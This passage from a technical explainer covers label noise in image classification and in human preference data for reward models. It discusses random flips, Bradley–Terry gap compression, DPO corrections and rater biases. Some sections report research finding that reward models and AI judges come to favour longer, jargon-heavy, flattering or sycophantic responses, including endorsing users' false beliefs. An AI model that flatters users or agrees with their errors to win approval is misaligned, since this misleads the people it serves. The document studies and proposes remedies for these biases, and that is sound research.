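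Extra information can break the tie, and the most direct kind is a set of clean labels. Checking a few dozen photographs in the region above would show whether they are dogs, cats or a mixture. But the checks have to cover every region where the error rate might differ. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) uses a small number of checks to give each recorded label a confidence score. For the web photographs of Clothing1M, its method trains a classifier on some of the checked images and calibrates it on others. The score is the probability that this classifier gives to the recorded label. In regions with few checked images, the scores are only as good as the classifier's calibration there.

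Collecting several independent labels for each photograph also helps, if the raters can see what the animal is. If 30% of the animals in the region really are cats and nobody makes mistakes, three raters will agree on every photograph. If all the animals are dogs and each rater errs 30% of the time, the three will disagree on 63% of the photographs. But they would disagree just as often if all the animals were cats and each rater erred 70% of the time. Repeated labels can separate errors from a real mixture, but working out which animal the photographs show still requires assuming that raters are usually right.

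That assumption can fail for whole groups of raters. In the tweets that Chong and colleagues used, the crowd workers' majority vote differed from the expert label for 20% of the words.

Otherwise the developer has to assume something about the errors. If the flip rates were equal and below 50%, "dog" would be the right answer in the example, but the developer still wouldn't know how many of the animals are cats. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*, allow any errors near the boundary but require the error rate to fall quickly towards zero as inputs become clearer. For a probable wolf with clean posterior η, the flip rate may be at most c₁(1 − η)^(1 + c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This limit excludes the maximum-gap errors, which do the most damage.

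### Evidence that real errors are of this kind

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, devised a test for class-dependent noise and applied it to Clothing1M. Under class-dependent noise, nothing in a picture except its true class helps to predict its recorded label, so a classifier can do no better than predict the most common recorded label for each true class. From the images with checked labels, they calculated that if the noise were class-dependent, any classifier should disagree with at least 38.2% of the recorded labels. A 50-layer residual network trained on half of the images disagreed with only 16.1% of the recorded labels in the other half.

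They put the probability of such a result under class-dependent noise at less than 10^(−21250). This figure treats the estimated transition matrix as exact, which it isn't, but the 22-point gap is large enough to allow for considerable error in the estimate. The network must have predicted many of the wrong labels from the pictures. This fits the small gain that Patrini and colleagues got on this dataset from a single transition matrix.

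The labels in Clothing1M come from text on shopping websites, so the result doesn't show that people make the same kind of errors when they look at images. The CIFAR-10 labels in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, often called CIFAR-10N, are better evidence. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave each image three labels, and about 18% of the individual labels were wrong. To test whether the errors depended on the features of an image, the study split each class into five clusters of similar images and calculated how often each cluster received each label. These frequencies differed between clusters of the same class by more than chance would explain (p = 1.8 × 10^(−36)).

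With 50,000 images, a tiny p-value shows that the errors depend on the input, but not how strongly. A rough estimate from the error rates is that all three workers would have been right on 56% of the images if each worker's errors had fallen on images at random. They were all right on 60%, so the errors clustered on certain images, but only moderately, and some of this clustering comes from differences between classes. All three workers gave the same wrong label on about 0.5% of the images, or roughly 240.

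The effect on accuracy also varies. Ordinary training on single workers' labels did 4.5 to 6 points worse than training on artificial errors with the same transition matrix. On CIFAR-100, where 40% of the human labels were wrong, the difference was only 1.2 points. Some of the errors there are debatable. Several photographs show a man holding a flatfish, and many annotators chose "man" where the official label is "flatfish".

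Labels taken from the web are harder to interpret. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, noted that earlier experiments controlled the noise rate only for artificial errors, and they built a benchmark with real web errors at rates from 0% to 80%. But raising the noise rate this way means intervening in the data, which may disturb the natural pattern of the errors, according to *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. Oyen and colleagues also object that in experiments with web labels, the images change along with the labels, so a change in accuracy can't be attributed to the wrong labels alone.

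### How robust training methods fare

Researchers developed many robust training methods on uniform or class-dependent noise. To test such methods on harder errors, Chen and colleagues trained a network on clean labels and averaged its output probabilities for each image over all of training. They then took the images with the highest average probability for a wrong class and relabelled them as that class. The table shows accuracy on MNIST at four noise rates.

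| Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.1% | 85.6% | 75.8% | 65.8% |
| Forward correction, estimated T | 93.9% | 85.4% | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Co-teaching | 95.8% | 91.1% | 86.2% | 79.3% |
| SEAL | 96.8% | 93.6% | 88.5% | 80.7% |

Under ordinary training, each extra percentage point of label noise lowers accuracy by about one point, as one would expect if the network learns the errors as part of the rule. Correcting for the noise with a single matrix makes little difference because the errors are spread so unevenly within each class.

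Chen and colleagues noticed that a network's output for the true class often rises and falls for a while before the network settles on the wrong label. Their method, SEAL, averages the outputs for each image over all of training, uses the averages as new labels, and trains again from scratch. It worked better than the other methods at every noise rate, but at 40% noise it still got about one digit in five wrong.

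Test accuracy also peaked much lower than under uniform noise, and on MNIST it started to fall very early in training. Early stopping therefore helps less here. Chen and colleagues point out that selecting the correctly labelled examples has a weakness too. If annotators mislabel every wolf in snow, even a perfect selection contains no wolves in snow, and the network never learns what they look like.

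A method that works well on uniform noise can lower accuracy when the noise depends on the input's features. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* tested D2L, which monitors training for signs that the network has begun to overfit, on CIFAR-100 with 35% of the labels wrong. D2L raised accuracy from 52% to 59% under uniform noise but lowered it from 38% to 28% under feature-dependent noise. Co-teaching's accuracy varied much less, at 57% under uniform noise and 55% under feature-dependent noise. Its small-loss rule evidently still removed many of the errors, even though losses separate right and wrong labels less well when the noise is feature-dependent.

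Zhang and colleagues compared more methods on CIFAR-10. Every artificial error in their feature-dependent noise replaces the most probable class with the second most probable one, and ambiguous images are more likely to be mislabeled. The last column of the table shows results with uniform errors added to the feature-dependent ones. The overall noise rates in their mixed datasets were between 50% and 70%.

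| Method | 35% feature-dependent | 70% feature-dependent | Feature-dependent plus 60% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.1% | 42.0% | 64.3% |
| Co-teaching+ | 80.0% | 40.7% | 55.5% |
| GCE (robust loss) | 80.7% | 36.5% | 67.4% |
| SL (robust loss) | 79.8% | 36.3% | 67.6% |
| LRT (label correction) | 81.0% | 41.5% | 59.2% |
| Progressive label correction | 82.8% | 42.7% | 72.2% |

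At 35% noise, every method beat ordinary training by two to five points. At 70%, all but one did worse than ordinary training, and the exception gained less than a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the failing methods are too cautious and use only a small, unrepresentative part of the data. The noise level is a simpler explanation, because when most images carry the label of their second most probable class, a method that learns from the labels will learn that class. Ordinary training did far better on the mixed errors than on the purely feature-dependent ones, 64% against 42%, although the noise rate was at most slightly lower. The uniform errors in the mix are spread over all the wrong classes, so they largely cancel.

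Zhang and colleagues proposed the last method in the table. It trains a network on the noisy labels and replaces a label only where the network disagrees with it and is highly confident. It repeats these two steps, lowering the required confidence whenever there is nothing left to correct. The method corrects the labels of the clearest examples first, and these corrections help with the harder ones. Zhang and colleagues proved that with unlimited data and a sufficiently good network, the final classifier agrees with the Bayes optimal one on nearly all inputs. The proof depends on their assumption that clear examples seldom have wrong labels. If annotators consistently mislabel a group of clear examples, the network becomes confident in the wrong label, and the method may then replace the few right labels in that group with wrong ones.

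The gains were moderate on real errors. Progressive correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 74.0% on Clothing1M, from 81.7% to 85.3% on a set of food photographs from the web, and from 79.4% to 83.4% on pictures of easily confused animals. The result on Clothing1M is well below the 80.4% that Patrini and colleagues reached with the help of checked labels.

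## Random mistakes in human comparisons

A person comparing two responses can make only one mistake, which is to pick the worse one. Random errors in labeling ten digits are spread over nine wrong answers, so digit labels tolerate much more random noise than comparisons do. Random flips in comparisons also distort a reward model's scores, even at noise rates low enough that the better response still ranks higher.

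### Two possible labels

With two classes, the tipping point (c − 1)/c is 50%. In the dilution design of Rolnick and colleagues, adding 20 random labels for every clean MNIST label left the right digit 1.5 times as common as any wrong one. If 20 comparisons with randomly chosen winners were added for every correct one, half of the random ones would be right by chance, so 11 of every 21 comparisons, or 52.4%, would be correct. The right answer would be only 1.1 times as common as the wrong one.

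As with any two-class labels, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)²:

| Flip rate (ε) | Comparisons needed for each clean one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.25 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |

### How flips compress the scores

Let P be the probability that a person prefers response A to response B. A recorded preference for A is either a real preference for A that escaped flipping, or a preference for B that did not:

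noisy P = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)P + ε

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, log(P/(1 − P)). Training matches the recorded frequencies, so the reward model learns the gap that belongs to the noisy P. With 20% flips:

| True gap | P | Noisy P | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.573 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.728 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.789 | 1.32 |
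| 6 | 0.998 | 0.799 | 1.38 |

When ε = 0.2, small gaps shrink to about 1 − 2ε = 0.6 of their true size, and large ones shrink more. No fitted gap can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε) = log 4 ≈ 1.39, because the mistakes turn even a unanimous preference into an 80 to 20 split.

Random flips also make large gaps hard to measure. Telling a true gap of 4 from one of 6, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 300 clean comparisons of the same pair. When 20% of the comparisons are flipped, it takes about 7,600, or 26 times as many. This is a much larger increase than the factor of 2.8 in the first table, which applies to finding the better response in a close pair.

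Flipping preserves the order within each pair, because noisy P is above one half exactly when P is. But the gaps no longer add up. If A's true score is 2 above B's and B's is 2 above C's, then A's is 4 above C's. After flipping, the recorded preferences imply gaps of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. No three scores can produce all of these gaps, so the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified. The gaps it fits depend on how common each pair is in the training set. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit puts A 0.79 above B and 1.58 above C.

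This can reverse the order of two responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose A is better than C by 4, B is better than D by 1.75, and D is better than C by 1.75, so A is better than B by 0.5. If the data contain only these three pairs, the fitted scores put A 1.32 above C and B 1.80 above C, which wrongly ranks B above A. Such indirect links are normal in preference data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that a typical response appears in only one comparison, so its score depends on what the network has learned from other pairs. It is unclear how often flips reverse the order in a real network.

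Whether the compressed gaps matter depends on how a developer uses the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, which is enough for picking the best of several. But reinforcement learning usually also penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the original odds between two responses by exp(gap/β), where β is the penalty's strength. With β = 1, a gap of 4 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by 55, while the compressed gap of 1.32 multiplies them by only 3.7.

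### How many comparisons are wrong

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) put the share of noisy preferences in common training data at 20% to 40%. They cite rates of 19% to 37% for human crowd workers and 15% to about 41% for AI judges and reward models. These figures mostly measure disagreement with a reference, such as an expert's choice or the dataset's existing label.

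In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the CleanLab tool to five public datasets and counted the labels it flagged as suspicious.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | People | 39.0% |
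| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | People | 47.8% |

The highest figures can't be rates of random flips. If 47.8% of the SHP labels were wrong at random, no reward model could agree with more than 52.2% of them on average, but Gao and colleagues list one that agrees with about 74%. The count for HH-RLHF covers 321,600 samples, roughly twice the number of comparisons in its training set, so Pan and colleagues probably judged each response separately. A good response that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled. The low figures are also unreliable as estimates of error, because CleanLab can miss consistent mistakes that its model has learned.

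Annotators can disagree without either of them making a mistake. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites a 73% rate of agreement between annotators on the quality of responses to general instructions. If every comparison had a right answer and each annotator independently missed it 16% of the time, two annotators would agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of comparisons. They would agree just as often if nobody made mistakes but 84% of people preferred one response in each pair and 16% preferred the other.

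In the first case, 16% of the labels are wrong and the fitted gaps are too small. In the second case, no label is wrong, and the fitted gap of 1.66 accurately describes how people's preferences divide. The Bradley–Terry model assumes the second case. It treats a minority choice as information about how close two responses are, so a developer who "corrected" every minority choice would destroy this information.

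### Reward-model accuracy after flipping

Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of four sizes and types. The table gives accuracy as a share of each model's peak accuracy.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (350 million parameters) | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama (1 billion) | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
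| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama-2 chat version (7 billion) | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

They call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", which somewhat overstates their robustness. Guessing already gives 50% accuracy, so reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak makes losses look small. If the peak were 70%, a model that kept 95% of it would have 66.5% accuracy and would lose about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. A model that kept 78.9% would have 55.2% accuracy and would lose about three quarters of that advantage.

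The original labels presumably contained errors too. When random flips combine, their factors of 1 − 2ε multiply. If 20% of the labels were already wrong at random, flipping a random 30% of all the labels would bring the noise rate to 38%.

Most of the losses are still mild, given that this much noise should have the same effect as cutting the dataset to 16% of its size. This is probably because reward models start from pretrained language models and gain little from extra comparisons. Cutting a dataset to 16% is equivalent to halving it 2.6 times. On SafeRLHF, where more data helped most, Shen and colleagues found an average gain of 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling, depending on the model. This predicts a loss of roughly 6% to 12%, and the measured losses on that dataset range from 6% to 15%.

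The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the flip rate rose, as the formula for noisy P implies. On UltraFeedback this improved calibration. The average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% flips, probably because the model had been overconfident and the flips lowered its confidence.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly slow decline with graded labels, which also record how strongly a rater prefers a response. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models score the better response higher, accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the training labels replaced at random, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters. It fell to 53.2% when all the labels were random. A label replaced at random can keep its original value, so in a simple two-way comparison, replacing three quarters of the labels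 would flip only 37.5% of them.

### What flips do to the language model

Gao and colleagues measured the effect on the language model itself. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but defines a response's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability at the start of training.

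Gao and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, on real comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote pairs of responses to summarization and dialogue prompts, and the gold model picked the winner of each pair. The researchers then corrupted a chosen share of these labels, trained the smaller model with DPO, and measured how often the gold model preferred the trained model's responses to those of the same model before DPO.

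Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate was above 50%, but training on completely random labels did harm.

Compressed gaps can explain this shape even without a shortage of data. Suppose the untrained model gives two possible responses to a prompt equally often, and the gold model always prefers the same one. With a flip rate of ε, the fitted gap is log((1 − ε)/ε). At the experiment's β of 0.5, DPO at its optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by ((1 − ε)/ε)². The trained model then gives that response 99% of the time with 10% flips, 94% with 20%, 84% with 30%, 69% with 40% and 50% with 50%. This decline steepens in much the same way as the decline in measured win rates. Limited data would reduce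 performance further near 50% flips, where each comparison carries very little information.

Gao and colleagues compared random flips with two other kinds of noise. In one, errors were more likely when the gold scores were close, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the other, they added random amounts to the gold scores before picking the winner. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate, and they concluded that only the rate matters. This conclusion holds only for the kinds tested, none of which favours any particular property of a response. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, using DPO. Its accuracy at picking the preferred response was 63.3% with the original labels, 62.3% with 10% random flips and 57.0% with 40%. When the flips depended on response length, flipping 10% lowered accuracy to 51.7%.

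The type of noise also affected which remedies worked. Gao and colleagues dropped every pair whose gold scores were too close, which removed over half of the data at the best settings. This raised win rates for both kinds of noise that concentrate on close pairs, but not for random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model generally didn't help, and more dropout made the results worse.

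Individual flips are hard to identify even when the true scores are known. If 20% of choices are flipped, a recorded choice that goes against a true gap of 4 has a 93% chance of being a flip. The chance falls to 65% for a gap of 2 and 29% for a gap of 0.5, so when two responses have close scores, most recorded choices of the worse one are genuine. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves that recovering every flip from one annotation per comparison requires gaps of the order of log n, where n is the number of comparisons. For 100,000 comparisons that is a gap of about 11.5, at which only one person in 100,000 would choose the worse response.

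### Noise that the Bradley–Terry model expects

In two other experiments, the chance of a wrong label depended on how close the two responses were in quality. Sun and colleagues used gold reward models to label 40,000 pairs and varied how strongly the labels depended on the difference in scores, which gave error rates from 5% to 38%. They then used each reward model trained on these labels to pick the best of 500 responses and checked the gold score of the chosen response.

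When fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, Bradley–Terry reward models did better than simple classifiers trained to predict whether a response would win without seeing its opponent. Above 10%, the reward models' performance declined more than the classifiers'. The label errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula at every noise level, with the true scores multiplied by a constant, so misspecification can't explain the decline. Limited data and the training method are more likely causes. Uniform label flips could give different results, because they would also make the gaps between scores inconsistent.

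Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the benefit of a reward model grows with the number of comparisons, M. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on these labels. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. They used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest average gold score it achieved.

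With noiseless labels, the improvement closely followed a + b√(log M), where a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation. With noisy labels, it still explained 95.1%. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels need more comparisons before the errors average out. The formula could fit well even if noise lowered performance, since a and b can take different values for noisy labels.

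The formula suggests why reward models can tolerate a large loss of information. If 30% random flips made 300,000 comparisons as informative as 48,000 without flips, √(log M) would fall from 3.55 to 3.28, less than 8%. If they made 600 comparisons as informative as 96, it would fall by 16%.

### Label smoothing and the debiased loss

A developer who knows the flip rate can allow for it in the loss. Let d be the model's score gap in favour of the recorded winner, and let ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) be the ordinary loss. Label smoothing, which DPO users call conservative DPO, treats each label as partly wrong:

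smoothed loss = (1 − ε) ℓ(d) + ε ℓ(−d)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this loss is biased, because its average over the flips differs from the loss on clean labels. They propose subtracting the second term and rescaling:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) ℓ(d) − ε ℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε)

This is a special case of Natarajan and colleagues' unbiased loss, with equal error rates for both classes, and it also works for training a reward model. Another option is the exact negative log-likelihood, −log[(1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)], which is forward correction for two classes. The table compares the losses for a pair whose model scores differ by 2, when 20% of the comparisons are flipped. The last column shows the score gap that the model would learn with each loss from unlimited comparisons of a pair whose true gap is 2.

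| Loss | Label agrees with the model | Label contradicts the model | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | 0.53 | 1.73 | 0.56 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.32 | 1.30 | 2 |
| rDPO | −0.54 | 2.79 | 2 |

Label smoothing makes the compression worse because, on average, it has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time at the same rate. The fitted gap falls from 0.99 to 0.56. The benefit of smoothing is that it discourages extreme confidence in memorised labels, since the smoothed loss for a single comparison is lowest at a gap of log 4 and rises beyond it. rDPO, like backward correction, instead rewards a network for memorising individual comparisons.

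Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a policy trained with rDPO has error of order (1/(1 − 2ε))√(k/n), where k is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons, so keeping the error fixed still takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data. The proof assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, apart from a normalising term, and that the starting model's responses cover the relevant features well. In experiments on film-review sentiment and HH-RLHF, rDPO did better than ordinary DPO and label smoothing. The researchers generated the noisy preferences themselves, so the errors matched the method's assumptions.

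The proof also assumes that the flip rate is known. rDPO is sensitive to errors in this rate, and overestimating it can do more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the true rate is 20% and the true gap is 2. If the developer assumes 10%, the fitted gap is 1.30, which is better than with no correction. If the developer assumes 30%, the loss has no minimum, and the gap grows for as long as training continues.

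Chowdhury and colleagues tune the flip rate by cross-validation. A single pair isn't enough to determine it, because a 73% preference could mean a gap of 0.99 with no flips or a gap of 2 with 20% flips. A developer could instead mix in comparisons with an obvious answer, such as a correct reply against gibberish, and count the wrong choices. These obvious comparisons serve the same purpose as anchor points. The estimate is only valid for the rest of the data if people make mistakes as often on hard comparisons as on obvious ones, which is plausible for accidental clicks but not for errors of judgement.

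## Consistent rater biases and how a reward model absorbs them

Random flips shrink the gaps between scores but don't favour any particular kind of response, whereas some human errors do. If raters tend to pick longer answers, or answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score length or agreement as if it were quality.

### How a preference for length enters the score

Let q be a response's quality, L its length in hundreds of words, and λ the strength of the raters' preference for length. Suppose they choose response A over response B with probability

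σ((q_A − q_B) + λ(L_A − L_B))

Grouping the terms by response gives

σ((q_A + λL_A) − (q_B + λL_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score of q + λL in place of q. Training matches the predicted probabilities to the recorded choices, so a flexible network with enough data learns q + λL, up to a constant for each prompt that has no effect on comparisons. More data makes the fit more exact, including the length term. The fit also doesn't reveal the bias, because the gaps are all consistent with one another, unlike those produced by random flips, and the biased score correctly predicts held-out comparisons from the same raters.

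With λ = 0.5, every 100 extra words count as much as half a unit of quality. The table shows how this affects a response that is one unit worse than the one it is compared with.

| Extra length of the worse response | Fitted gap | Share of raters who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 27% |
| 100 words | −0.5 | 38% |
| 200 words | 0 | 50% |
| 300 words | +0.5 | 62% |

When the worse response is 300 words longer, most raters choose it. Asking more people about each pair increases the error rate, which reaches 68% with a majority vote of three.

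When the worse response is 100 words longer, the better one still scores higher. In classification, an error that leaves the right label with the highest score doesn't change the answer. But a reward model's output is the score itself, and the worse response's deficit has shrunk from 1 to 0.5, which affects any language model trained on the scores. The bias can also change rankings. Suppose the training pairs never differ by more than 100 words and always have a quality gap of one unit, so the majority is right about every pair. The network still learns the bonus for length. If it applies the same bonus per word to larger differences, it will wrongly rank a response that is 300 words longer and one unit worse above its rival.

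A reward model can absorb a bias that only some raters have. If half of the raters have a λ of 1 and the rest have a λ of 0, the longer of two equally good responses that differ by 100 words wins 61.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% if every rater had a λ of 0.5. Opposite biases of equal strength cancel when the responses are equally good, and otherwise slightly shrink the reward gap between them.

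### Consistent errors that do no harm

An error can be perfectly consistent and still leave the reward model unaffected. Suppose a harsh rater judges every response to be two points worse than it is. Both scores in a comparison fall by the same amount:

(q_A − 2) − (q_B − 2) = q_A − q_B

The rater's harshness therefore doesn't change their choices. A dislike of the prompt's topic cancels in the same way. These biases cancel only when the same person judges both responses. If a developer builds comparisons from separate grades, a good response with a harsh grader can lose to a worse one with a lenient grader. When graders get their responses at random, such errors act much like random flips.

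A habit of choosing whichever response appears first is also consistent, but the reward model doesn't receive the order in which the responses appeared. If the developer shuffles the order, the habit helps each response half the time. A habit worth one unit of score would then shrink a true score gap of 1 to about 0.8, without favouring any kind of text. A reward model can absorb a bias only if the bias separates two responses to the same prompt and depends on something the network can detect in the text.

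*Beyond Binary Preferences* seems to show that systematic label errors do less harm than random ones. The paper used labels with seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels, and 82.8%, 82.9%, 80.8% and 84.6% when 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels were moved by one level. Replacing all the labels at random reduced accuracy to 53.2%. The paper attributes the difference to its learned thresholds, the cut-off points that turn a score gap into one of the seven levels, which it says absorb systematic biases.

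The experiment doesn't test a bias like the one in the length example, because each label moved up or down with equal probability. The shifts were unrelated to the content of the responses and mostly averaged out. They were also small: moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't turn a preference for A into a preference for B. Random replacement reverses three in seven of the labels that express a preference, so the experiment compares small errors with large ones. A test of rater bias would, for example, move every label towards the longer response. The scores would absorb that shift, because the thresholds are the same for every pair and can't adjust to whether the longer response is A or B.

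### Length, format and agreement in real comparisons

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites Saito and colleagues (2023) for a positive correlation between length and human preference in HH-RLHF. It also reports a test of length bias in which a language model applied the rule of preferring the longer response. The rule reproduced 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models, and 57.7% in PRISM, another collection of human comparisons. If length were the only difference between the responses, these rates would correspond to a score gap of about 0.3.

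Raters may favour longer answers for their length or because those answers are better, and the recorded choices alone can't show which. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Bu and colleagues (2025) on removing length from the reward, either by balancing the data or by giving length its own output in the network. Both methods lowered the reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where raters favour the longer response. Removing either a bias or a genuine preference would lower agreement with the raters who have it, so these results don't settle the question either.

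In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared biases in training pairs with biases in the reward models trained on them. They examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which other developers had used to train the study's four reward models. When only one response in a pair used lists or similar structure, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

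They then tested the reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They used a language model to make each answer longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep the rest unchanged. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models' preferences were closest to people's on structure, differing from the human majority's on only about 15% of the pairs. People and models favoured the structured version at about the same rate. For jargon and vagueness, the models' preferences differed from the majority's on more than half of the pairs.

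Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies small imbalances in the data. Their main evidence is that the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model, but −0.12 with those of the human judges. This is hard to interpret as magnification, since the judges on average slightly disliked what the model favoured. The judges were also not the people who had labelled the training data.

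Part of the difference may come from counting choices instead of measuring scores, which can make a reward model look far more biased than its raters even when it has reproduced their bias exactly. If raters pick the response with more jargon 54.4% of the time and nothing else separates the two, a model that fits their choices exactly scores that response only 0.18 higher. But the response with the higher score always counts as the model's choice, so the model would favour jargon in 100% of such pairs.

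Another well-documented bias is toward agreement with the user, which is called sycophancy when the user is wrong. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted human preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this bias enters a Bradley–Terry reward. If raters reward agreement, the learned score can be higher on average for responses that endorse a false belief than for those that correct it. This happened on a non-trivial share of benchmark prompts in the paper's experiments. On the remaining prompts, the bias may still have reduced the correct answers' lead.

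Labels made by language models can have the same problem. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language model judges chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, a language model given written principles for judging responses. The principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the fitted reward still gave it a positive weight.

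Training on human comparisons can also weaken a reward model's bias towards style. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a reward model before and after its developers added HH-RLHF to its training data. The researchers had a language model mark 19 features in the dataset's 160,800 pairs and estimated how much each feature contributed to the score. The contribution of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, while that of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. The model had apparently acquired its strong preference for eloquence from the earlier datasets.

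After training, the reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs. Where the reward model had disagreed with the raters both before and after training, the language model that marked the features agreed with the raters only 34% of the time. Where the reward model had agreed with them both times, that figure was 86%. One explanation is that many of the disputed choices were scattered mistakes, which the reward model averaged out instead of learning.

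### A hypothesis about raters under strain

The biases above are fairly stable tastes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that working conditions could create others. Raters who spend long periods with distressing material might come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. If many raters work for the same vendor under the same conditions, their judgments could shift in the same direction, and checks of rater agreement would not detect the change.

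The paper's worked example assumes that raters make 20% of the judgments under strain, and that strain raises the probability of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points. The overall probability then rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, so a pair that would otherwise split raters evenly moves from 0.50 to 0.53, and the fitted score gap moves from 0 to about 0.12. The shift is the same whether or not the raters' errors are correlated, but correlation makes it harder to detect. With independent raters, it takes about 1,100 judgments to distinguish 0.53 from 0.50 by two standard errors. In one of the paper's scenarios, where raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, it would take about 23,000.

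The arithmetic is sound and applies to any shared bias, but nobody has yet measured this one. Evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence about preference ranking is limited, and they propose an audit. If they are right, the preference for validating responses should grow with a rater's exposure to distressing content, and its effect on trained models should be strongest for prompts about crisis or loss and weak for neutral questions. It would count against the hypothesis if raters' choices stayed stable over time after controlling for changes in topics, instructions and the models being compared.

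Only companies with records on individual raters can test the first prediction. Outsiders can test the second on released models, but a positive result would be weaker evidence because a company might have trained its model to be warm on purpose.

### Removing a bias the developer can name

The most direct remedy is to model the bias by fitting the raters' choices with q + λL and then dropping the λL term, just as forward correction drops the transition matrix after training. However, the comparisons determine only the total effect of length. If some of that effect reflects real quality, the developer has to either decide how much to remove or measure the bias separately, for example with pairs that careful judges consider equally good.

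Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs. They had a language model add the unwanted feature to a rejected response, then labelled the result as worse than the original chosen response. This reduced the reward models' average disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 points for vagueness, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the correction, the models had favoured structure about as much as people did and sycophancy less, so there was no excess preference to remove.

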